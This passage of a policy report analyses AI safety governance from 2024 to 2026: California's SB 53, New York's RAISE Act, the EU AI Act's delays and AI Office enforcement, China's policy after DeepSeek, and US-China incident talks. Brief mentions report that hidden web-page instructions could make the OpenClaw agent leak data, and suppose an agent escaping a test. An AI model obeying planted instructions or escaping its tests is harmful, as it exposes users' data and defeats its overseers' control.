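California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a less strict bill, SB 53. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe their safety tests when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

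California's SB 53 restored much of what Trump had revoked. Biden's order required confidential reports to the federal government, but SB 53 makes developers publish much of the information. Outsiders can therefore check whether a company follows its own plan, though they will not see details that would help an attacker or a competitor. As under Biden's order, no official can block a release.

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump issued an order meant to discourage state AI laws. Legislators had first agreed to bring the act closer to SB 53, which gave the industry a weaker law. The changes lowered the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to report safety incidents to New York within 72 hours.

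Both states could act quickly because a proposal was ready, which fits Kingdon's framework. Legislators in California had been arguing over frontier safety for almost a year when the loss of Biden's order ended the federal duty and gave them a better case for acting.

### Parties and voters

Both governors who signed these laws are Democrats, as are the laws' sponsors, but the partisan division was less clear in Congress. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and almost every Republican senator voted against the 2025 ban on state AI laws. Some of those senators cared more about states' rights, child safety or artists' copyright than about frontier models, so the vote does not show that they wanted frontier safety rules.

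The sharper division among Republicans was between the White House and the states. In February 2026 the White House told legislators in Republican-governed Utah that it opposed a Republican's bill to require safety plans from frontier developers. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, publicly argued for his state's right to regulate AI. Pressure like the White House's can make an issue partisan even when voters of both parties agree, because it makes sponsoring a bill politically riskier for legislators of only one party.

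Polls suggest that voters largely agreed. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But respondents give up nothing by answering a poll question, and few voters choose a candidate mainly because of AI.

Campaign groups spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted a single national policy and opposed state rules like New York's RAISE Act. Its main target was the act's author, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

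The midterms are weak evidence of what voters think about AI safety, partly because of how these groups campaigned. Advertisements against Bores attacked his former job at the software company Palantir, which works for the immigration authorities, rather than his AI law. A group that expected voters to dislike AI regulation would have attacked the law. The cryptocurrency industry used the same method in 2024, when its campaign group spent more than $100 million on advertisements that seldom mentioned cryptocurrency.

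Such spending is aimed at politicians as much as at voters. A state legislator who sees a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, even if that colleague wins. There is no way to count how many bills legislators have decided not to write for this reason.

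## The EU AI Act under economic pressure, 2024–2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages until August 2027. Within two years, EU legislators had postponed the largest group of duties, those for high-risk systems such as hiring software, while the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule. A change of leader explains much of the shift in Washington but not in the EU, where Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission throughout. However, the European Parliament moved to the right in the June 2024 elections, which made it easier to find votes for lighter rules.

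### Draghi, Trump and DeepSeek

The first pressure came from inside the EU. On 9 September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness*, a report commissioned by von der Leyen. He estimated that the EU needed an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year to keep up with the United States and China. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He criticised the AI Act for putting extra duties on general-purpose models above a computing threshold that some leading models already exceeded.

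Trump's return to office added American pressure on the EU. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders against excessive regulation of AI, and ten days later Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital rules or taxes burdened American companies. In April the US mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. Trump repeated the tariff threat in August, weeks after the US and EU agreed on a trade deal.

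DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. R1 came close to the best American reasoning models, and DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at less than $6 million. European leaders could take some comfort from this, because it suggested that a latecomer could catch up without spending as much as American companies.

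The drive to simplify EU law owes more to Draghi, and to the European companies that had long made similar complaints, than to Trump or DeepSeek. In July 2024, von der Leyen had already promised to cut companies' paperwork. The Commission published its plan for acting on Draghi's advice nine days after Trump's inauguration and the release of DeepSeek's R1, so officials must have written most of it before either event.

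The EU's later changes also match American demands poorly. Washington objected most to the rules on large platforms and general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies. The EU kept the model rules on schedule and postponed the high-risk rules, which also apply to thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers. The changes match Draghi's position much better. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules but accepted that the first bans had caused no major complications and that the code of practice had clarified what model developers had to do.

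This doesn't rule out American influence. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering delays after pressure from the Trump administration and large technology companies. A government facing tariffs also has reason to deny that it is giving way. Fear of retaliation could also have made officials more cautious about enforcement, which would not show up in a legal text.

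DeepSeek's influence is the hardest to find. In a committee record of the French Assemblée nationale, an MP mentions it between the American plan for giant data centres and Europe's investment pledges, and it seems to have mattered mostly as an argument for spending. No amendment to the AI Act can be traced to it. If anything, R1 was a reason for stricter rules, since outside estimates put its training below the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, but legislators left the threshold unchanged.

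### The Paris summit

On 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and von der Leyen said that the EU would mobilise €200 billion.

Macron's and von der Leyen's totals were both announcements, the weakest form of funding commitment. Macron's added up the plans of companies and foreign investors, including a campus that the United Arab Emirates valued at €30 billion to €50 billion. Private investors pledged about €150 billion of von der Leyen's total, and the EU side was to provide the remaining €50 billion, initially from existing programmes. Her plan included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models.

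By the Paris summit, safety had become one subject among several. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained no new commitment to test frontier models. Britain refused to sign, saying in part that the text did too little on national security. The summit still served as a deadline, as Bletchley had. The scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio came out less than two weeks earlier, and several companies published the safety plans they had promised at the previous summit in Seoul.

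### The end of the AI Liability Directive

On the summit's second day, the Commission adopted its 2025 work programme, which listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The Commission had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI win compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's breach of its duties caused the harm, unless the company showed otherwise.

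The Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive on the same day that Vance gave his speech against regulation in Paris, and critics saw a concession to Washington. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, denied this and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive. The Commission's official reason was that it foresaw no agreement on the text. That is plausible, because national governments had made little progress on it and many doubted that it was still necessary after the EU revised its general product liability law in October 2024 to cover software.

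The revised law, however, covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so an applicant whom hiring software rejects unfairly still has to rely on national law. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the AI liability directive through Parliament, opposed its withdrawal. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that he was still complaining in autumn 2026 that the Commission had neglected AI liability, and that other members want to add liability provisions to the AI Act.

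The Commission formally withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025. Because the directive had never become law, the Commission could drop it alone, whereas any change to the AI Act needed the agreement of Parliament and the member states.

### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause or grace period. On 19 November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

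An omnibus is a single bill that amends many rules at once. The AI package was the seventh of ten omnibuses the European Commission had proposed since February 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission estimated that the package would save businesses and governments between €297 million and €433 million. It prepared no impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature".

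The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that enough technical standards and guidance were available, and no later than fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept only the final dates. This gave companies certainty, but also the longest possible delay, even if the standards arrive early.

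Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Talks with the Council failed in April, but the two reached a deal on 7 May. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have started.

| Duty | Original date | New date | What changed besides the date |
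|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | Unchanged | Stricter: new bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material, from December 2026 |
| Training staff to understand AI | February 2025 | Unchanged | Companies must support staff learning, but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | Almost nothing |
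| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale | Nothing |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 | Lighter paperwork for mid-sized firms; shorter registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk |
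| High-risk AI inside products, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 | Narrower definition of a safety component; machinery moves to its own sector's law |

Parliament and the Council reversed some of the Commission's proposed cuts. The Commission had wanted to relieve companies of the training duty entirely and to abolish registration for systems that providers themselves exempt, but the legislators kept weaker versions of both requirements. They also shortened the delay to the marking rules for AI-generated content by two months and added the bans on sexual images after apps that "undress" people in photographs spread widely.

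The sixteen-month delay to the high-risk rules will exempt many more products, because a system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030, but private employers' systems have no such deadline.

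### The rules that started on time

The duties for general-purpose models, which legislators had added after ChatGPT's release, began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The code of practice was ready in July 2025, and 27 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed it by mid-September, but Meta refused to sign.

The Commission could not punish anyone for the first year. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained powers that Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as three escalating steps. The Office can first demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require changes, restrict the model's sale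 or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office used the first power quickly. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

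The omnibus delayed the rules for thousands of companies but strengthened the AI Office's supervision of a few very large ones. The Office alone will supervise AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For those systems, its officials can enter company premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover.

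The model rules were also easier to put into effect. They bind a small number of developers, one body in Brussels enforces them, and the code was ready in time. The high-risk rules depend on 27 countries appointing authorities and on two standards organisations finishing long technical texts. This may be why the model rules were not delayed, regardless of ministers' views.

### The AI Office's staff and money

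In December 2024 the AI Office had about 85 staff, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) gave these figures and called for more than 200 people to work on the rules alone. By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office had not yet found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. Its salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 are far below what AI companies pay, recruitment takes months, and staff must be EU citizens.

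In 2026 Virkkunen told an MEP that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The total is roughly what the Commission planned when it created the office in 2024. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the safety unit at 36 people days before the new powers began, so the office may have lost staff or counted them differently.

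Estimates of the staff needed for AI supervision vary with who makes them and which tasks they include. The Commission calculated that the omnibus's new supervision duties alone would take 53 full-time posts, of which 38 would be new and 15 could be filled by moving existing staff. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports, about four times the number in the current safety unit.

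The Commission planned to spend about €11.9 million on the new duties up to the end of 2027. It expected to take most of this from Digital Europe, the EU's programme for spreading digital technology, just as its 2021 plans for supervision had relied mostly on money moved from elsewhere. Parliament and the Council added a clause that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". The office can cite this clause in a budget dispute, but the clause does not guarantee it any specific sum.

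| Purpose | Sum | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | €46.5 million | Reported budget, period unclear |
| New supervision duties, 2026–2027 | €11.9 million | Commission estimate, mostly moved from other lines |
| Helping businesses and public bodies adopt AI (Apply AI Strategy, October 2025) | About €1 billion | Announcement, drawing on existing programmes |
| AI factories, the EU's public computing centres for AI, 2021–2027 | About €10 billion | EU and national money |
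| Gigafactories | €20 billion | Announcement |

The announced sum for adopting AI is about twenty times the AI Office's budget, and the sum for computing centres is more than 200 times that budget. Some gap is natural because inspectors cost less than supercomputers, and the sums cover different periods. Britain's institute, a similar body, is a more useful comparison. It had £66 million for 2025–26, well above the €46.5 million that Transformer reports for the AI Office, although it has no law to enforce.

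### Practical delay or deregulation?

The Commission, Parliament and the Council said they postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were not ready. The AI Act requires, for instance, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the detail to these standards. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply, but without one it has to interpret the law itself and may get it wrong. Europe's standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. Danish Standards, one of the national bodies involved, gives the same explanation in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

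National governments were late as well. They had until August 2025 to name their authorities, but by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission about their contact points. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites this count from a European Parliament briefing. If the rules had started in August 2026, many countries would have had nobody ready to enforce them.

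More than 120 civil society groups saw the omnibus package as deregulation. In November 2025 they warned of a historic rollback of digital rights, objecting also to a companion proposal on data protection. According to Uuk's summary of their September 2026 article, New York Times reporters Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang concluded that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act and that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. Voss, a political ally of von der Leyen, also thinks enforcement is too weak, so the complaint is not confined to her opponents.

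The Commission's proposal contains evidence that the Commission wanted to weaken the law, but also that it was responding to missing standards. The proposal opens with competitiveness and lighter burdens and turns to missing standards only later. But it also offered to start the rules early once the standards were ready, which a Commission that only wanted to weaken the law would be unlikely to do. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the result for a broad pause.

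Missing standards are enough to explain a delay, but not the other changes. The EU could have narrowed the definition of a safety component, weakened the training duty and removed machinery from most of the Act even if every standard had been finished. The Commission also has less of an excuse than companies do, because the AI Act lets it write "common specifications" when standards are late. The amending law lists the absence of these specifications among the reasons for postponement.

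The delay in standards best explains the timing of the postponement, and Draghi's programme best explains the cuts that came with it. The standards should exist in 2027, so a second postponement then would be much harder to defend on practical grounds.

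## China after DeepSeek, 2025–2026

DeepSeek's R1 model was a national triumph in China, while in Europe it served mostly as an argument for spending more on AI. The hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng had founded DeepSeek in 2023, and the company let anyone download R1. A week after the model's release in January 2025, DeepSeek's app led Apple's American download chart, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

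Baumgartner and Jones expect policy to move when a technology's image changes, for better or worse. Their account fits R1 better than Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which R1 does not meet because it harmed nobody. The United States had restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese leaders had reason to fear that their companies would stay behind, but R1 suggested that they might catch up.

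The government showed its support for the company at once. On the day of the release, Liang attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang heard comments on the government's annual work report. On 17 February Xi Jinping invited him to a symposium with the heads of Alibaba, Huawei and other large private firms. Hospitals and city governments installed DeepSeek's models within weeks. Leaders therefore had more to lose from slowing developers down, but also more AI in daily use to supervise.

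### How priorities move without contested elections

In China, a change of priorities usually starts with the Communist Party's leaders and reaches companies last. The Politburo, the party's top two dozen officials, regularly invites an expert to lecture it, and state media then publish Xi's remarks, which officials treat as instructions. At a session on AI on 25 April 2025, three months after R1's release, Xi devoted much of his remarks to self-reliance in chips and software. He also asked for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable", a phrase he had used at the Politburo's previous session on AI in October 2018. The leadership was therefore still talking about safety after DeepSeek's success.

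Other documents turn such remarks into tasks for officials. Five-year plans set goals that officials' careers can depend on, but the goals don't legally bind companies. The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes an annual legislative plan listing the bills it intends to prepare, but it can drop a bill without explanation. Ministries can issue binding rules for companies within months. Standards committees write technical requirements that are mostly voluntary in formal terms, but regulators often expect companies to follow them before approving a product.

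Ministries also have different priorities. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, puts the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, on the side of control, and the economic planning commission and the industry ministry on the side of speed. Lee admits that the division is rough, since the industry ministry helped write the labelling rules. The "AI+" programme of August 2025 shows how strong the side of speed had become. It aims for new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Officials have published no comparable target for safety.

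### Commitments before and after R1

Several commitments that look like responses to DeepSeek were under way before it.

| Commitment | Date | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision to set up an AI safety supervision system | July 2024 | Officials, not companies |
| Safety pledge by 17 companies | December 2024 | No |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | No |
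| AI in the national emergency plan | February 2025 | Government bodies |
| Labelling rules for AI-generated content | Draft September 2024, in force September 2025 | Companies |
| Comprehensive AI law | In the legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, absent in 2025 | Never passed |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | The state, with no new duty for companies |
| Five-year plan for 2026–2030 | March 2026 | Officials |
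| Rules on AI companions | In force July 2026 | Companies |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No |

The party's Central Committee made the 2024 commitment in a long decision on economic reform, in a passage on public safety that also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity. The wording does not specify which dangers the system should cover, because the Chinese word *anquan*, as Lee notes, means both safety and security.

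The companies' pledge also came before R1. An industry alliance close to the government coordinated it, and 17 companies, including DeepSeek, promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour and do safety research. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek did not sign the alliance's second version in 2025, and the Chinese companies that had joined the international pledge made at the 2024 Seoul summit had not kept it. However, Lee cites a report that DeepSeek runs internal evaluations for severe risks without publishing the results, which outsiders cannot check.

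### An institute for foreign partners

China launched its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes at the Paris summit in February 2025, three weeks after the release of R1. The timing was a coincidence. Other countries' safety institutes had formed an international network without China in November 2024, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published just before the summit, presents the new body as a bid for a place in that group.

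The China AI Safety and Development Association has different names for its English- and Chinese-speaking audiences. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and calls it a "research network". Its members are existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute. The association cannot order companies to submit models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), in the first detailed study of it, described its influence within China as uncertain.

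At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, the association ran the event's first plenary on safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that belongs to the association, found the government's accompanying plan for global AI governance detailed on safety but unclear on implementation.

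### The law that left the plan

Of China's AI commitments, the comprehensive AI law is the one DeepSeek most likely displaced. The State Council announced that it would prepare the law a few months after ChatGPT's release, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences soon published a model text that would have required a permit for AI on a "negative list" of risky uses and created a national AI regulator. The bill was in the State Council's plan again in 2024. In May 2025 the State Council replaced it with a vaguer promise of legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI.

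The sequence fits the theory that R1 made leaders reluctant to burden a successful industry, but the State Council gave no reason, and there were other causes. Two years of work had produced no official draft. Trump had just ended the American reporting requirement and Brussels was under pressure to loosen its own law, so Beijing risked little by waiting. Chinese regulators had also been getting most of what they wanted from narrow rules, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI, which they can revise much faster than a statute. Academics still discuss an AI law, and Concordia AI's newsletter reported new expert drafts as late as October 2026.

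China's labelling rules took effect on schedule on 1 September 2025. They require providers to put a visible or audible mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for these marks. The Cyberspace Administration had published its draft in September 2024, before R1 was released. The rules mainly target fraud and rumour, which became somewhat more urgent once R1 made a capable model freely available.

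Legislators then put AI into statute in a much weaker form, through an October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The new article commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It places no obligations on companies, but it gives ministries a firmer basis for later rules, which may be its main use.

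The party's recommendations for the five-year plan, also from October 2025, follow the same pattern. The party called for the full rollout of AI+ and for better AI laws and ethical rules, and in a separate passage listed AI with biosecurity and nuclear security among the fields in which the state needs stronger capabilities. The national legislature approved the plan in March 2026.

### New rules and standards in 2026

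The emergency plan had more practical effect than its general wording suggests. Standards officials followed it with a standard for responding to AI emergencies, according to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter. In spring 2026 they set up a group to write AI safety standards. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were one of six priorities in the year's work plan. By then, an open-source agent called OpenClaw had become popular. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make OpenClaw leak data, and a week later the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, AI Safety in China reported.

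China's binding rules of 2026, which took effect on 15 July, cover chatbots that act as companions. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes their ban on AI partners for children. The harms involved are serious and have identifiable victims, and Britain's Labour government was also willing to legislate on harms of this kind while its frontier AI bill waited.

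Chinese courts have begun to fill part of the gap left by the missing AI law. In *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, Yablonskaya (2026) explains an opinion from the Supreme People's Court on who pays when AI causes harm. For software, a victim must show that the provider was at fault. Developers owe more care the more autonomously their systems act, and the court applies a harsher standard to robots and other physical AI. The EU had withdrawn its own AI liability proposal a year earlier.

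The government's plainest language on catastrophic risk is in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. The national cybersecurity standards committee, which the Cyberspace Administration supervises, issued the first version in September 2024 and the third in September 2026. The latest version recognises the risks that people could lose control of AI and that AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

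### What can be known about money

China publishes no separate budget for AI safety. The central government planned to spend 398 billion yuan on science and technology in 2025, 10 percent more than the year before, but the published total does not show how much was for safety research. The large published figures for AI are for industry. State investors registered an AI industry fund of about 60 billion yuan on 17 January 2025, three days before DeepSeek released R1, so the fund cannot have been a response to that release. In March 2025 the planning commission announced a venture capital fund that it expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan for AI and other new technologies over twenty years. That figure is an announced target, and most of the money would come from other investors.

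Outsiders cannot add up China's government grants for AI safety, so researchers use substitutes such as published research, which reflects that funding. *The State of AI Safety in China (2024)* counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models in the half-year before May 2024, and found that 11 research groups had written a large share of them. This is a useful baseline from before R1, but it measures activity rather than spending, and a university paper may have cost the state very little.

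Staff numbers are less useful because the association has no payroll of its own that outsiders can inspect. Researchers at its member institutions also have other duties, so counting them all would inflate the total, just as relabelled money does.

Testing requirements are probably the best substitute for budget figures, because they force companies to spend money that never appears in a state budget. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and providers had to assess their services before registration. But the tests mostly check for forbidden content, so only part of the spending is on safety in the British or American sense.

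State-affiliated bodies also offer voluntary tests. CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 safety evaluations (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), and in July 2026 the authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models that covers data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2026 that its AI laboratory would set up a department for alignment and preparedness. It would be the first at a Chinese frontier developer, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). If that is right, the leading companies had no dedicated department of this kind for almost two years after the 2024 pledge.

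### Talks with the United States

Chinese and American officials held one formal meeting on AI risk under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. That November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks then stopped. When Xi mentioned cooperation on AI to Trump in October 2025, American officials did not acknowledge that the subject had come up.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026 and gave it concrete form when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters on 20 September that he had suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, wrote only that the two sides had discussed AI issues.

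| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | The presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental AI dialogue | Bessent called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three main achievements |
| Washington, September 2026 | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" |
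| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control | Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details |

The September accounts in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) agree on the substance. However, the White House announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua kept "AI" throughout.

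Neither the US nor China has defined what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes this about the American side and quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who insisted that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Leaving the term undefined makes the channel easier to agree to, but the channel may be of little use when it is needed, because each side would have to decide under pressure whether an event counts. If a company's agent escaped a test, for example, one government might treat it as an incident and the other as a trade secret.

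Trump and Xi added little when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a Xinhua article, reports that Trump asked for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, in that order, and mentions no progress on the dialogue or the channel. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no written statement of the agreement. Euronews' headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), summarised their disagreement, and the dispute over American limits on AI chips remained unresolved.

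Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that failure is most likely to come from within the Chinese and American governments. Without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and approve follow-up, agreement between leaders yields "a channel rather than a process". China's division of work among ministries and the small budget of CAISI on the American side make this a reasonable concern.

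### Steady policy, political control or diplomacy?

The timing of China's policies supports the view that its approach has been steady. The party asked for a supervision system before R1 and again afterward, and regulators kept revising their framework and adding rules. China had no equivalent of Trump's revocation of Biden's order. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists to show that their concern about advanced AI is genuine. The statements are real, but the selection is one-sided, since MIRI, an American research institute, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence and needs China to be willing to cooperate. In July 2026 Xi attended the Shanghai conference for the first time.

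However, steady wording about AI safety is weak evidence that the policy itself is safe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that important parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies", because the party's political goals come first. Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) adds that Chinese models carry the party's information controls wherever people adopt them.

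A September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, supports these critics. He listed six kinds of AI risk and, as Lee describes it, began with political security and the danger that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. He called for stronger party leadership and domestic technology, not slower development. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank analysed the risk of losing control of highly capable AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to AI Safety in China.

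Others suspect that Beijing's safety talk is mainly diplomacy. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a participant in the Biden administration's efforts recalls that Beijing was cold to the subject at first, then engaged once it saw that the world was looking to the two powers and that taking part had little downside. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects no good faith from Beijing and would combine a narrow dialogue with the tightest possible export controls. When American executives asked for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called the idea fearmongering. That is some evidence of bad faith, but it is weak, because Trump rejected the same idea, and a government can take a risk seriously and still refuse a pause that would preserve its rival's lead.

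Political control and diplomacy explain the binding measures and the association well, but not why regulators would warn Chinese companies about biological weapons and loss of control in a domestic technical document. A government that cared only about censorship would not have needed to do that. Officials most likely believe these risks are real but rank them below political stability and growth, a ranking that R1 reinforced but did not create.

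Mandatory pre-launch tests for dangerous abilities would be strong evidence against that reading. The Cyberspace Administration already decides which public chatbots may launch, and it could add such tests by revising a standard, without waiting for an AI law. In the autumn of 2026, those dangers were still left to the voluntary framework.

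## The wars in Ukraine and Iran

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A war can weaken a government's AI safety agenda by taking money and officials' time, or redirect it towards weapons, hostile states and cyberattacks. Britain's taskforce, the Bletchley summit, Biden's executive order and the EU's rules for general-purpose models all date from 2023, the second year of the Ukraine war, so that war did not stop governments from working on AI safety.

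### Why the AI Act leaves out the military

The AI Act does not cover systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a drone that chooses its own targets is outside the EU's main AI law. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine cannot have caused this gap, because the Commission set military AI aside in its White Paper of February 2020 and excluded purely military systems from its April 2021 proposal, ten months before the invasion.

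The EU treaties explain the exclusion better, because they make national security the sole responsibility of each member state and give EU institutions little say over armies. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, also left national defence out of its 2024 AI convention, and its statute has excluded the subject from its work since 1949.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion grew during the war in Ukraine. By December 2022 the Council's draft excluded national security as well as military uses. The Parliament's 2023 draft excluded only military uses, but the Council prevailed in the final talks. The war may have hardened governments' position, but they had resisted applying EU law to their intelligence services for years, most visibly in disputes over the storage of phone records. The Act still applies when a military system is moved to civilian or police work, and a company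 that sells the same product to an army and a hospital must follow the Act for the hospital.

### What Europe cut to rearm

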